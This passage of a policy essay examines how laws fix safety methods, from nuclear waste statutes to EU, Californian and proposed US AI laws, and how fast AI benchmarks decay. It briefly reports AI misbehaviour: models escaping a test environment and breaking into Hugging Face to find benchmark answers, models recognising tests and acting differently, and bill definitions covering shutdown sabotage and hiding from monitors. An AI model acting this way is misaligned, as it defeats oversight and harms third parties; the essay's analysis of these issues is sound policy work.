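They collected 32 reported initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They counted an initiative as "planned adaptation" if it combined a prior commitment to reconsider the policy from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that reconsideration. Only five qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

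The researchers excluded over half of the 32 programmes because they could not confirm that these had happened or had changed anything substantial. The excluded programmes included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence and did nothing with it. NHTSA, the car safety agency, had published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result.

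The survey was exploratory. Its cases came from suggestions by lawyers and officials, and some reviews may have taken place that nobody could confirm. But the researchers were looking for programmes with a reputation for review, so the share among all rules is probably even lower than five in 32.

The air pollution programme shows how a working review can change a rule. Scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks their summary before policy officials consider whether to change the limit. The EPA at first limited all airborne dust and soot. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress funded much of the research with the coming reviews in mind. The reviews relaxed some standards and tightened others, which suggests they were not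 just a way to make rules stricter.

But the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. A scheduled review therefore needs someone who can sue to enforce it.

McCray and colleagues noticed that outsiders had imposed these systems on the agencies, usually through Congress. They conjecture that agencies resist because firms may be less willing to comply with a rule that could soon change, officials don't want to look indecisive, and a small budget hardly covers new rules. They also suggest that companies might prefer a rule they dislike to an unpredictable one.

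They also make an argument for reviews that applies to laws that name a method. If everyone treats a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research that might overturn it. With a review date, scientists and their funders know when somebody will want the answer. The idea has spread since then, and IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a conference where participants discussed applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and medicine.

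All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot change the rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the regulator and the manufacturer of resisting a repair. By the time of the survey, authorities had adopted more than 80 percent of the board's safety recommendations.

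### When the law expires instead

A rule stays in force if its scheduled review does not happen, but it expires if the legislature does not renew it by its sunset date. A sunset clause is therefore much harder to ignore than a review clause, but it can remove good laws as well as bad ones.

Congress created a security programme for high-risk chemical plants in 2006, fearing that terrorists might steal or blow up their chemicals. Plants could choose their own security measures, because the law barred officials from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure if the plan met the required standard. But the programme's authority was temporary, so Congress had to keep extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the authority expired that month. After that, inspectors could not require plants to follow their plans.

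The evidence about chemical plants had not changed. The sunset date required a decision anyway, and Senate rules let a single opponent block it. A sunset clause makes most sense when losing the requirement for a while would do little harm. For an unproven safety method, a gentler version would end the requirement to use that method but keep the underlying duty to be safe.

### Forbidding the law to name a technology

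The E-SIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid nationally and limited how states can regulate them. A state can set its own procedures for electronic contracts, but these must not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to" any specific technology, according to the U.S. Code. Utah's 1995 law had given this kind of preference to signatures with certificates.

The ban has exceptions. A state may require a particular kind of signature when it is the buyer. The Act puts a similar limit on regulators, but lets them set performance standards to keep required records accurate and accessible. Regulators may also require a specific technology for those records if doing so serves an important government objective.

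This clause removed the risk that each state would back a different kind of signature, and it let businesses adopt whatever customers would accept. But it also stops states from favoring a safer method. If typed names turned out to be easy to forge, Utah could not give better-protected signatures greater weight in ordinary contracts without permission from Congress. A ban on naming a method can thus be as hard to change as a mandate to use one.

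The European Union took the opposite approach without obvious serious problems. Its 2014 rules give a "qualified" signature, which relies on a certificate much like Utah's, the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but they also bar courts from rejecting other electronic signatures merely because they are electronic.

A ban of this kind works best between levels of government, because Congress can bind the states but not a later Congress, which could name a signature technology in an ordinary statute.

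### Nuclear waste laws that kept alternatives alive

The clauses described so far adjust a choice a legislature has already made. France and Canada instead passed laws that set out what had to be studied before anyone chose how to handle nuclear waste.

In France, protesters had stopped the government's search for a disposal site by 1990. The law of December 30, 1991 then ordered research in three areas for up to fifteen years:

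- separating the longest-lived radioactive elements and turning them into shorter-lived ones, known as transmutation
- burying the waste deep underground, either reversibly or permanently, with the help of underground laboratories
- packaging the waste and storing it at the surface for a long time

An independent commission reported on the research every year. At the end of the research period, the government had to give parliament an overall assessment and, if appropriate, a bill to authorize a repository. This deadline led parliament to pass a new law in June 2006, which made deep disposal the main solution but continued research in the other two areas. By then, the evidence had narrowed the choice by showing that transmutation would need new types of reactor and would still leave waste to bury.

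The 2006 law also required that the repository remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defined reversibility as letting later generations either continue the project or reconsider it and change course. But keeping the tunnels open requires maintenance and guards, and it prevents the rock from fully isolating the waste.

Options that a law kept open were sometimes lost in practice. The French law referred to laboratories in the plural, and the government wanted one in clay and one in granite. Protesters drove away the officials looking for a granite site in 2000, so France built only one laboratory, in the clay at Bure in the east. The proposed repository, Cigéo, is nearby. Its rock therefore never had a direct competitor, much like the rock at Yucca Mountain, although the choice between burial and storage stayed open until 2006.

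In 1998 a Canadian federal review panel found that a plan to bury nuclear fuel waste deep underground was, on balance, technically safe enough at that early stage, but that it lacked broad public support. The Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 required the owners of the waste to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization. Within three years, the organization had to study deep burial in the ancient rock of the Canadian Shield, storage at the reactors and storage at one central site. It could also study other approaches.

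In 2005 the organization recommended a fourth approach, "Adaptive Phased Management". Under this plan the waste is eventually buried deep underground, but the work proceeds in stages and can include a period of shallow underground storage. The waste is monitored throughout and can be retrieved. The federal cabinet chose this approach in June 2007. The Act also lets the organization propose a new approach if technical obstacles block the chosen one, and the cabinet can approve it without a new act. The American law only told the Secretary to stop work and report to Congress.

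In November 2024 the organization selected a site in northwestern Ontario after the nearby town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to proceed. It had kept South Bruce as a second candidate until then, and voters there had narrowly supported hosting the repository that October. The project still needs a federal impact assessment and licences, and another First Nation, Eagle Lake, has challenged the site selection in court. The organization hopes to open the repository in the early 2040s.

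### Are flexible waste laws any faster?

Neither country has buried any of this waste yet. The French law of 2006 aimed to open a repository in 2025, but Andra, the national waste agency, did not apply for permission to build it until January 2023, 31 years after the 1991 law. In the United States, DOE applied 26 years after the 1982 Act and 21 years after Congress chose Yucca Mountain. Judged by the time taken to reach an application, the American law looks better.

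However, the American application did not lead to a repository, and DOE is now looking for sites again. France and Canada each have a site and an agency that still wants to build there. Finland, which is furthest along, compared several sites before its parliament approved one in 2001, and its law let the host municipality refuse. Studying alternatives does not seem to be why France and Canada were slow, since France spent more years preparing its application after 2006 than it had spent on the three areas of research.

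The laws were not the only reason for the progress. Canada's Act does not require a willing host, and the organization adopted that condition itself. French governments have continued despite ongoing protests around Bure, which a state like Nevada could have turned into lawsuits and Senate votes. But the two laws clearly let officials change or refine the method without first undoing a ban on the alternatives.

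## What AI laws and bills fix in their text

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had enacted safety laws for AI developers, and several bills were pending in Congress. Most of these measures concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. None of the measures prescribes a safety technique as precisely as the Oil Pollution Act prescribes a double hull. But a legislature can also fix which models a law covers, who tests them and which accidents count, and those choices can be just as hard to change.

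The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier model bill, SB 315, in 2026.

The federal bills have made less progress. Two House committees received the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, was still gaining cosponsors in October but had not had a recorded vote, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). Congress has not passed an older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal either. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

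### Which models the laws cover

Most of these measures use the amount of computation in training to separate models that might cause a catastrophe from the rest. The EU Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many people use it.

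The Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", the EU's version of delegated power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the change takes effect. By contrast, the AI Act took more than three years to become law after it was proposed.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applied most of SB 53's duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

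The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can help someone design a weapon, and better algorithms later cut this to 5 × 10^25. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the bill's threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The EU's present threshold would still cover the model.

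One reason to allow increases is that, as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 with models that are harmless by the standards of the day. Officials kept raising the old speed threshold for computer exports for the same reason. But the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency, which will often be a reason to lower the threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in money instead. It covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. A fixed sum buys more computation as prices fall, so the amount of computation needed to reach the threshold would also rise. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could broaden or narrow them.

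The FRONTIER Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" is harder to change. The bill gives no official the power to adjust it, so Congress would have to do so. The definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If a model helped with thirty separate attacks that killed five people each, none would meet the definition, although 150 people would have died.

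### What developers have to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act does not name a protocol. Developers can follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 or, once one exists, an official European standard. Those that do neither must show the Commission that their alternative is adequate. Meta, for example, would have to do this because it declined to sign the code.

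This works much like an equivalence clause, except that the default method is in a code rather than in the statute. The choice of protocol is therefore at grade 3. The Commission can have the code revised, and the state of the art can change without a vote. Only the duty to do adversarial testing is in the Act itself.

SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must publish the results of their assessments. They choose the tests, so the method is as open as in grade 1, but the law doesn't fix a result for them to reach.

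The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and early in 2026 they dropped the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit. If yearly audits prove too infrequent for companies that release several models a year, the Illinois legislature will have to change the interval.

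The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate system. It would require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

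To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, or that a model it had approved was not safe enough, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it.

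Different verifiers could therefore use different tests at the same time, and they could adopt a better test without a vote in Congress. This measure is grade 2 with some competition between verifiers. It is also the only one of these measures that would directly penalize a tester for using an outdated test.

The penalty would work only if officials were willing to use it. If only two or three verifiers had licences, revoking one could leave a major developer with nobody to check it, so the Under Secretary might tolerate outdated methods. Developers would also choose their own verifier and might prefer one with easy tests. The bill partly addresses these problems by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

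The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead have the government test AI models. Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to disclose their models' data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and design before deployment, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a sympathetic summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or nationalization.

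The Energy Department could change its tests at any time, but only Congress could replace it. The bill would also fix when developers must disclose information. According to the MIRI summary, they would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, although internal use could already cause harm. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. Congress would not have to act on the Energy Department's plan, just as it did not have to act on the report that the 1987 nuclear waste law required if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable.

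### Do open duties let developers set their own test?

Some critics object that current AI laws fix too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out in late 2025 that SB 53 does not require a company's commitments to be any good. A developer could in effect publish a framework saying that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law has no systematic check on whether companies keep their promises, so the state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

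A version of this complaint applies to Article 55. In a young field, the state of the art is largely whatever the leading developers do. Suppose three companies use a multiple-choice biology exam to test whether their models could help someone make a dangerous virus. A fourth company that uses the same exam can say it meets the state of the art, even if the exam is a poor measure of what a person could do with the model's help. Engineers from the leading developers are also likely to help write any official standard, since few others have the experience.

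But under the EU Act, the Commission can challenge developers' decisions. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The complaint is therefore much stronger against SB 53 than against Article 55, though the Commission has had these powers only since August, so it is too early to tell how it will use them.

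Writing a particular test into the statute would stop companies from choosing weak ones, but it would also keep the test in place after it stopped being useful. ARI instead wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures based on industry best practices, and to update what the law covers. This approach is grade 2. It would answer the complaint about vagueness without making a test permanent, provided that the agencies actually set the standards.

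The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. However, the Act's underlying test of safety is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Reasonable people could disagree widely about both, so the test's effect would depend heavily on how strictly the Under Secretary and the verifiers applied it.

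### Labels on AI-made content

The laws on labelling come closest to naming a method. Article 50 of the EU Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty began to apply to new systems in August 2026. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act's preamble gives examples of suitable techniques, including watermarks (patterns hidden in the content) and metadata (information stored in the file alongside it).

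California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio but not text. Each item must carry a hidden disclosure that conveys, where feasible, the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically possible. The company must also offer the public a free tool that can detect the disclosure.

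Both laws let companies choose the marking technique, so a company could switch from one kind of watermark to another, but neither accepts an alternative to marking AI content. If cameras attached a secure signature to genuine photographs and people learned to distrust pictures without one, this might expose fakes better than watermarks do, but AI companies would still have to mark their output. In 2025, California's legislature added a duty for camera makers to offer information about where a picture came from, starting in 2028, but kept the duty on AI companies.

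The decision to use marking is therefore at grade 4, while the choice of technique is at grade 1. Congress similarly required double hulls but left the Coast Guard to set the gap between the layers. If marking itself stopped being useful, neither the Commission nor any Californian agency could drop the duty. The words "technically feasible" excuse a company from doing the impossible, but they do not let it do something else instead.

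California can at least amend its law quickly. In October 2025, thirteen months after the original Act became law, the state postponed its effective date from January to August 2026.

### A duty to be able to switch a model off

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to have the technical capability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, developers would also have to be able to slow their models. But the bill itself lists slowing among several measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring, along with disabling a capability or going back to an earlier version.

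The bill names no technique for shutting a model down, so one company might cut the power to its servers and another might revoke the passwords that let software reach the model. The government would publish voluntary standards for shutdown. The bill is therefore at grade 1 on shutdown methods, even though being able to switch a model off is only one way of preventing harm.

The rigid part is the definition of a "covered incident", which would determine when companies must report a problem and when the Secretary may order a shutdown. It includes cases where a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

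The exclusion is sensible because developers try to provoke this behaviour in tests so that they can fix it before release, and they would have a reason to test less if every successful attempt counted as an incident. But tests can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* observed that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, although the sponsors had cited this episode in support of the bill.

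The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so a government lawyer might argue that the test ended when the models got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's evaluation was structured. The Secretary could not settle this by rule, because the yearly updates would cover only the definitions of companies and systems. If a court read the exclusion broadly, Congress would have to amend it.

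The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exclusion for tests. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The only test incidents the bill excludes are those in which a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. Developers would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, describes kill switch proposals as unclear about who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when. The two House bills illustrate the problem. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable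 90-day periods.

The FRONTIER Act would also make the Commerce Department's procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other official, including the President, could do so, and no other law would authorize it unless that law expressly referred to the section creating that procedure. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so if Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable.

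This clause resembles an exclusivity clause, but it excludes other legal powers. The Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when it imposed export controls that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could still restrict exports for other reasons, but a similar order based on imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow the new procedure.

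### How preemption can make a state rule permanent

States can change their AI laws fairly quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and its governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. Quick changes can also weaken protection. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

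ARI used SB 53 to explain how preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, could cause lock-in. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can probably update SB 53 when the yearly recommendations arrive. If Congress copied the same text into federal law and barred the states from adding to it, only Congress could update the definitions, and it can take years to amend a law even when most people agree. Congress could thus "lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology".

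In the model from the earlier section, preemption increases *D*, the amendment lag, even though the rule's text stays the same. If the flexible alternative is fairly good (*f* = 0.7) and the loss from an obsolete rule is moderate (*c* = 0.5), a rule that names a solution and stays useful for eight years is worthwhile only if the legislature can replace it within two. Colorado replaced its rule in that time, but Congress took six years to remove the oxygen requirement for petrol.

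Preemption also stops states from having different versions of a rule. If Illinois audits developers every year and California doesn't, researchers can eventually compare the two. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made a similar point when he called the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

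The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. California's SB 53 mainly covers disclosures and incident reports, and requires no outside audits. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. It is unclear whether duties that states enacted before the federal law would count as "new". Even if they did not, California could not add to its own later.

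As introduced, this ban has no end date. An earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, limited it to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose even the three-year ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Fiefia, who signed the letter, was still criticizing that version in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But a ban with a sunset date would cause less lock-in than the July bill's permanent one, because Congress would have to act to extend it.

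The sponsors want a single standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. States have already created such a patchwork. Their legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the count of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker for the models the FRONTIER Act covers, because few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations. But the bill's ban would protect developers of every size from state duties of these kinds.

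The bill would also avoid part of the problem that ARI described, because the Under Secretary could update the requirements for frameworks and verifiers by rule. But officials could not lower the threshold or change the definition of catastrophic risk, and states could no longer fill those gaps with their own disclosure or audit rules.

Trahan may remove the ban's most restrictive feature. Her November 19 outline would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law, an arrangement known as floor preemption. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves her chances. With a floor, an outdated federal rule would do less damage because California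 could still go beyond it, but companies would again face different rules in different states. Courts might also have to decide whether a state law with stricter audits but looser reporting counts as more protective.

### Do any of them reach grade 4 or 5?

Every statute fixes something that only the legislature can change, even if only the date it takes effect. The table therefore grades the safety method separately from the other details fixed in the text.

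| Measure | Grade of the safety method | What only the legislature can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model evaluations | 3: a code of practice or an adequate alternative | The duty to do adversarial testing |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI output | 4 for marking, 1 for the technique | The duty to mark |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 4 for marking, 1 for the technique | The duty to mark and the details a mark must convey |
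| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 1, but with no fixed result | The compute and revenue thresholds |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 4 for the yearly audit | The interval between audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 2: licensed verifiers propose the tests | Any cut in the threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ban on state rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 1: any technique that can stop the model | The exclusion of incidents in testing |
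| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 2: the Energy Department picks the tests | The choice of the department as tester |

The two marking laws reach grade 4 for a technical method. Illinois' bill also reaches grade 4, but for an audit, and auditors can change what they look for when checking safety. SB 53 could move up the scale without a change in wording if Congress adopted its text as a national standard and barred the states from altering it.

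None of the measures reaches grade 5. The FRONTIER Act would block state rules and competing emergency powers, but developers could use any safety technique, and government agencies could fund research on all of them.

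## Whether AI mandates would share the fragility

No AI law passed so far names a safety method as firmly as the 1987 law named Yucca Mountain, but lawmakers could pass one that does, particularly after an accident. How fragile such a law would be depends mostly on how long the chosen method keeps working and how fast the legislature can replace it. Some of the best evidence on how long AI methods last comes from benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

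### How long AI tests last

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which passes if the program then runs correctly on a hidden set of checks. Engineers chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each candidate. Developers soon quoted the score in announcements of new models. Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised others to stop too (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

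OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them. One check, for example, rejected any fix that lacked a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84 percent. The best score had already reached 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could recite the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so the models must have seen them in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

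OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the faulty checks were too strict, and others passed incomplete fixes.

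Mathematics tests have also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's hardest set of problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, dates from July 2025, when the best model scored 6.3 percent, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent and called the test saturated, meaning that it had almost no room left to measure improvement. Epoch also had to repair the test during this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and 7 removed in June.

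METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, timed on human experts, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On May 8 it warned in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite still works for weaker models, but it stopped being reliable for the strongest ones just over three months after it was enlarged.

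El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that early image-recognition benchmarks drove progress for years, but benchmarks now go from nearly impossible to saturated in months. They think this is why regulators require evaluation without specifying how to do it, since detailed rules would be "both fragile and quickly obsolete".

These examples may exaggerate how quickly a legal test would age. Leaked answers affect public benchmarks most, and a government could keep its test secret. Saturation also matters less for some legal purposes. If a law imposed security duties for any model that scored above 50 percent on a hacking test, saturation would only mean that the duties applied to every leading model. The test would stop working if a dangerous model could score low, or if regulators needed to tell the strongest models apart.

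Researchers are also designing tests that might last longer. According to the summary of a May 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, or tasks at which human experts do better. Lawmakers would probably value easy grading most. Epoch's newest mathematics test keeps it by having software check proofs for 68 unsolved problems. The best model solved two of them in September 2026, so models still have plenty of room to improve, but Epoch AI already expects published solutions to enter training data (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

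### Other measures that are weakening

A test also loses value if models behave differently when they recognize it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Anthropic reported that year that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Good results may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

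Monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which many safety researchers considered promising, has also become less reliable.

Most AI laws use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models they cover, and this measure has also become a poorer guide to capability. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI had got more out of the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason through problems. Epoch expected this to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably need more computation again. Unlike a saturated test, a threshold can therefore become misleading for a while and then recover.

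### How fast the law would have to change

In the model of naming a method, if the flexible alternative is fairly good (*f* = 0.7) and an outdated rule causes a moderate yearly loss (*c* = 0.5), naming the method is worthwhile only when the amendment lag is at most a quarter of the method's lifetime.

| Measure | Useful life | Longest lag that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | 4.5 months |
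| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| METR's January 2026 suite, for the strongest models | Just over 3 months | Less than 1 month |

Legislatures rarely move that fast. Even California took thirteen months to amend its AI labelling law, and the oxygen rule for petrol lagged by six years. A test that worked for 18 months and then stayed in the law for another six years would have an average yearly benefit of (1.5 − 3) / 7.5, or −0.2, which is worse than having no rule.

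Delegated power would not always be fast enough either. The objection period alone for a change to the EU's compute threshold can last six months, which is longer than the 4.5 months.

These limits depend on invented values. If the flexible rule were weak (*f* = 0.5), the permitted lag for an 18-month test would double to nine months. But a lag of several years would make sense only if the alternative were much worse or the outdated test were nearly harmless.

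### An imagined law that required one score

Suppose that Congress had passed a law in the autumn of 2024 requiring developers to run SWE-bench Verified before releasing a model. Any model that scored 80 percent or more would have needed strict protection against theft, because a model that good at programming might also be good at hacking.

By February 2026 the best models scored near that line, but which side a model fell on would have been weak evidence of its hacking ability. A model that had seen more of the answers in training could score 82 percent, while a more skilled model that had seen fewer could score 78 because of the faulty checks. The law would then have protected the less skilled model and not the more skilled one.

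A legislature that acts quickly can still choose a bad replacement. If Congress had promptly put SWE-bench Pro into the statute on OpenAI's advice, it would have had to amend the law again when OpenAI withdrew that advice.

A score also depends on how the tester runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 percent with another that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Astra solved 2 of Epoch's 68 problems with a budget of $300 for each, and 5 when Epoch allowed larger budgets and repeated attempts. A statute that specified only a score would let developers pick the settings that suited them. One that also fixed the harness and the budget would contain two more details that could become outdated.

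Officials could also move a model across the legal limit by correcting the test. If the limit were 50 percent on a benchmark of 50 problems, a model that solved 27 would score 54 percent and be over it. If the agency then found faults in seven of the problems the model had solved and removed them, the score would fall to 20 of 43, or about 47 percent, and the duties would no longer apply. The agency might have good reasons, since Epoch removed seven faulty problems from its own test, but outsiders would struggle to tell an honest correction from a favour to the developer.

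### An imagined law that required tests with safeguards off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If testers ask the public version of a model to help design a weapon, they may learn only that it refuses, not what a thief could do with it after removing the safeguards. A 2024 statute might therefore have required developers to turn off every model's safeguards and test it for dangerous capabilities before each release.

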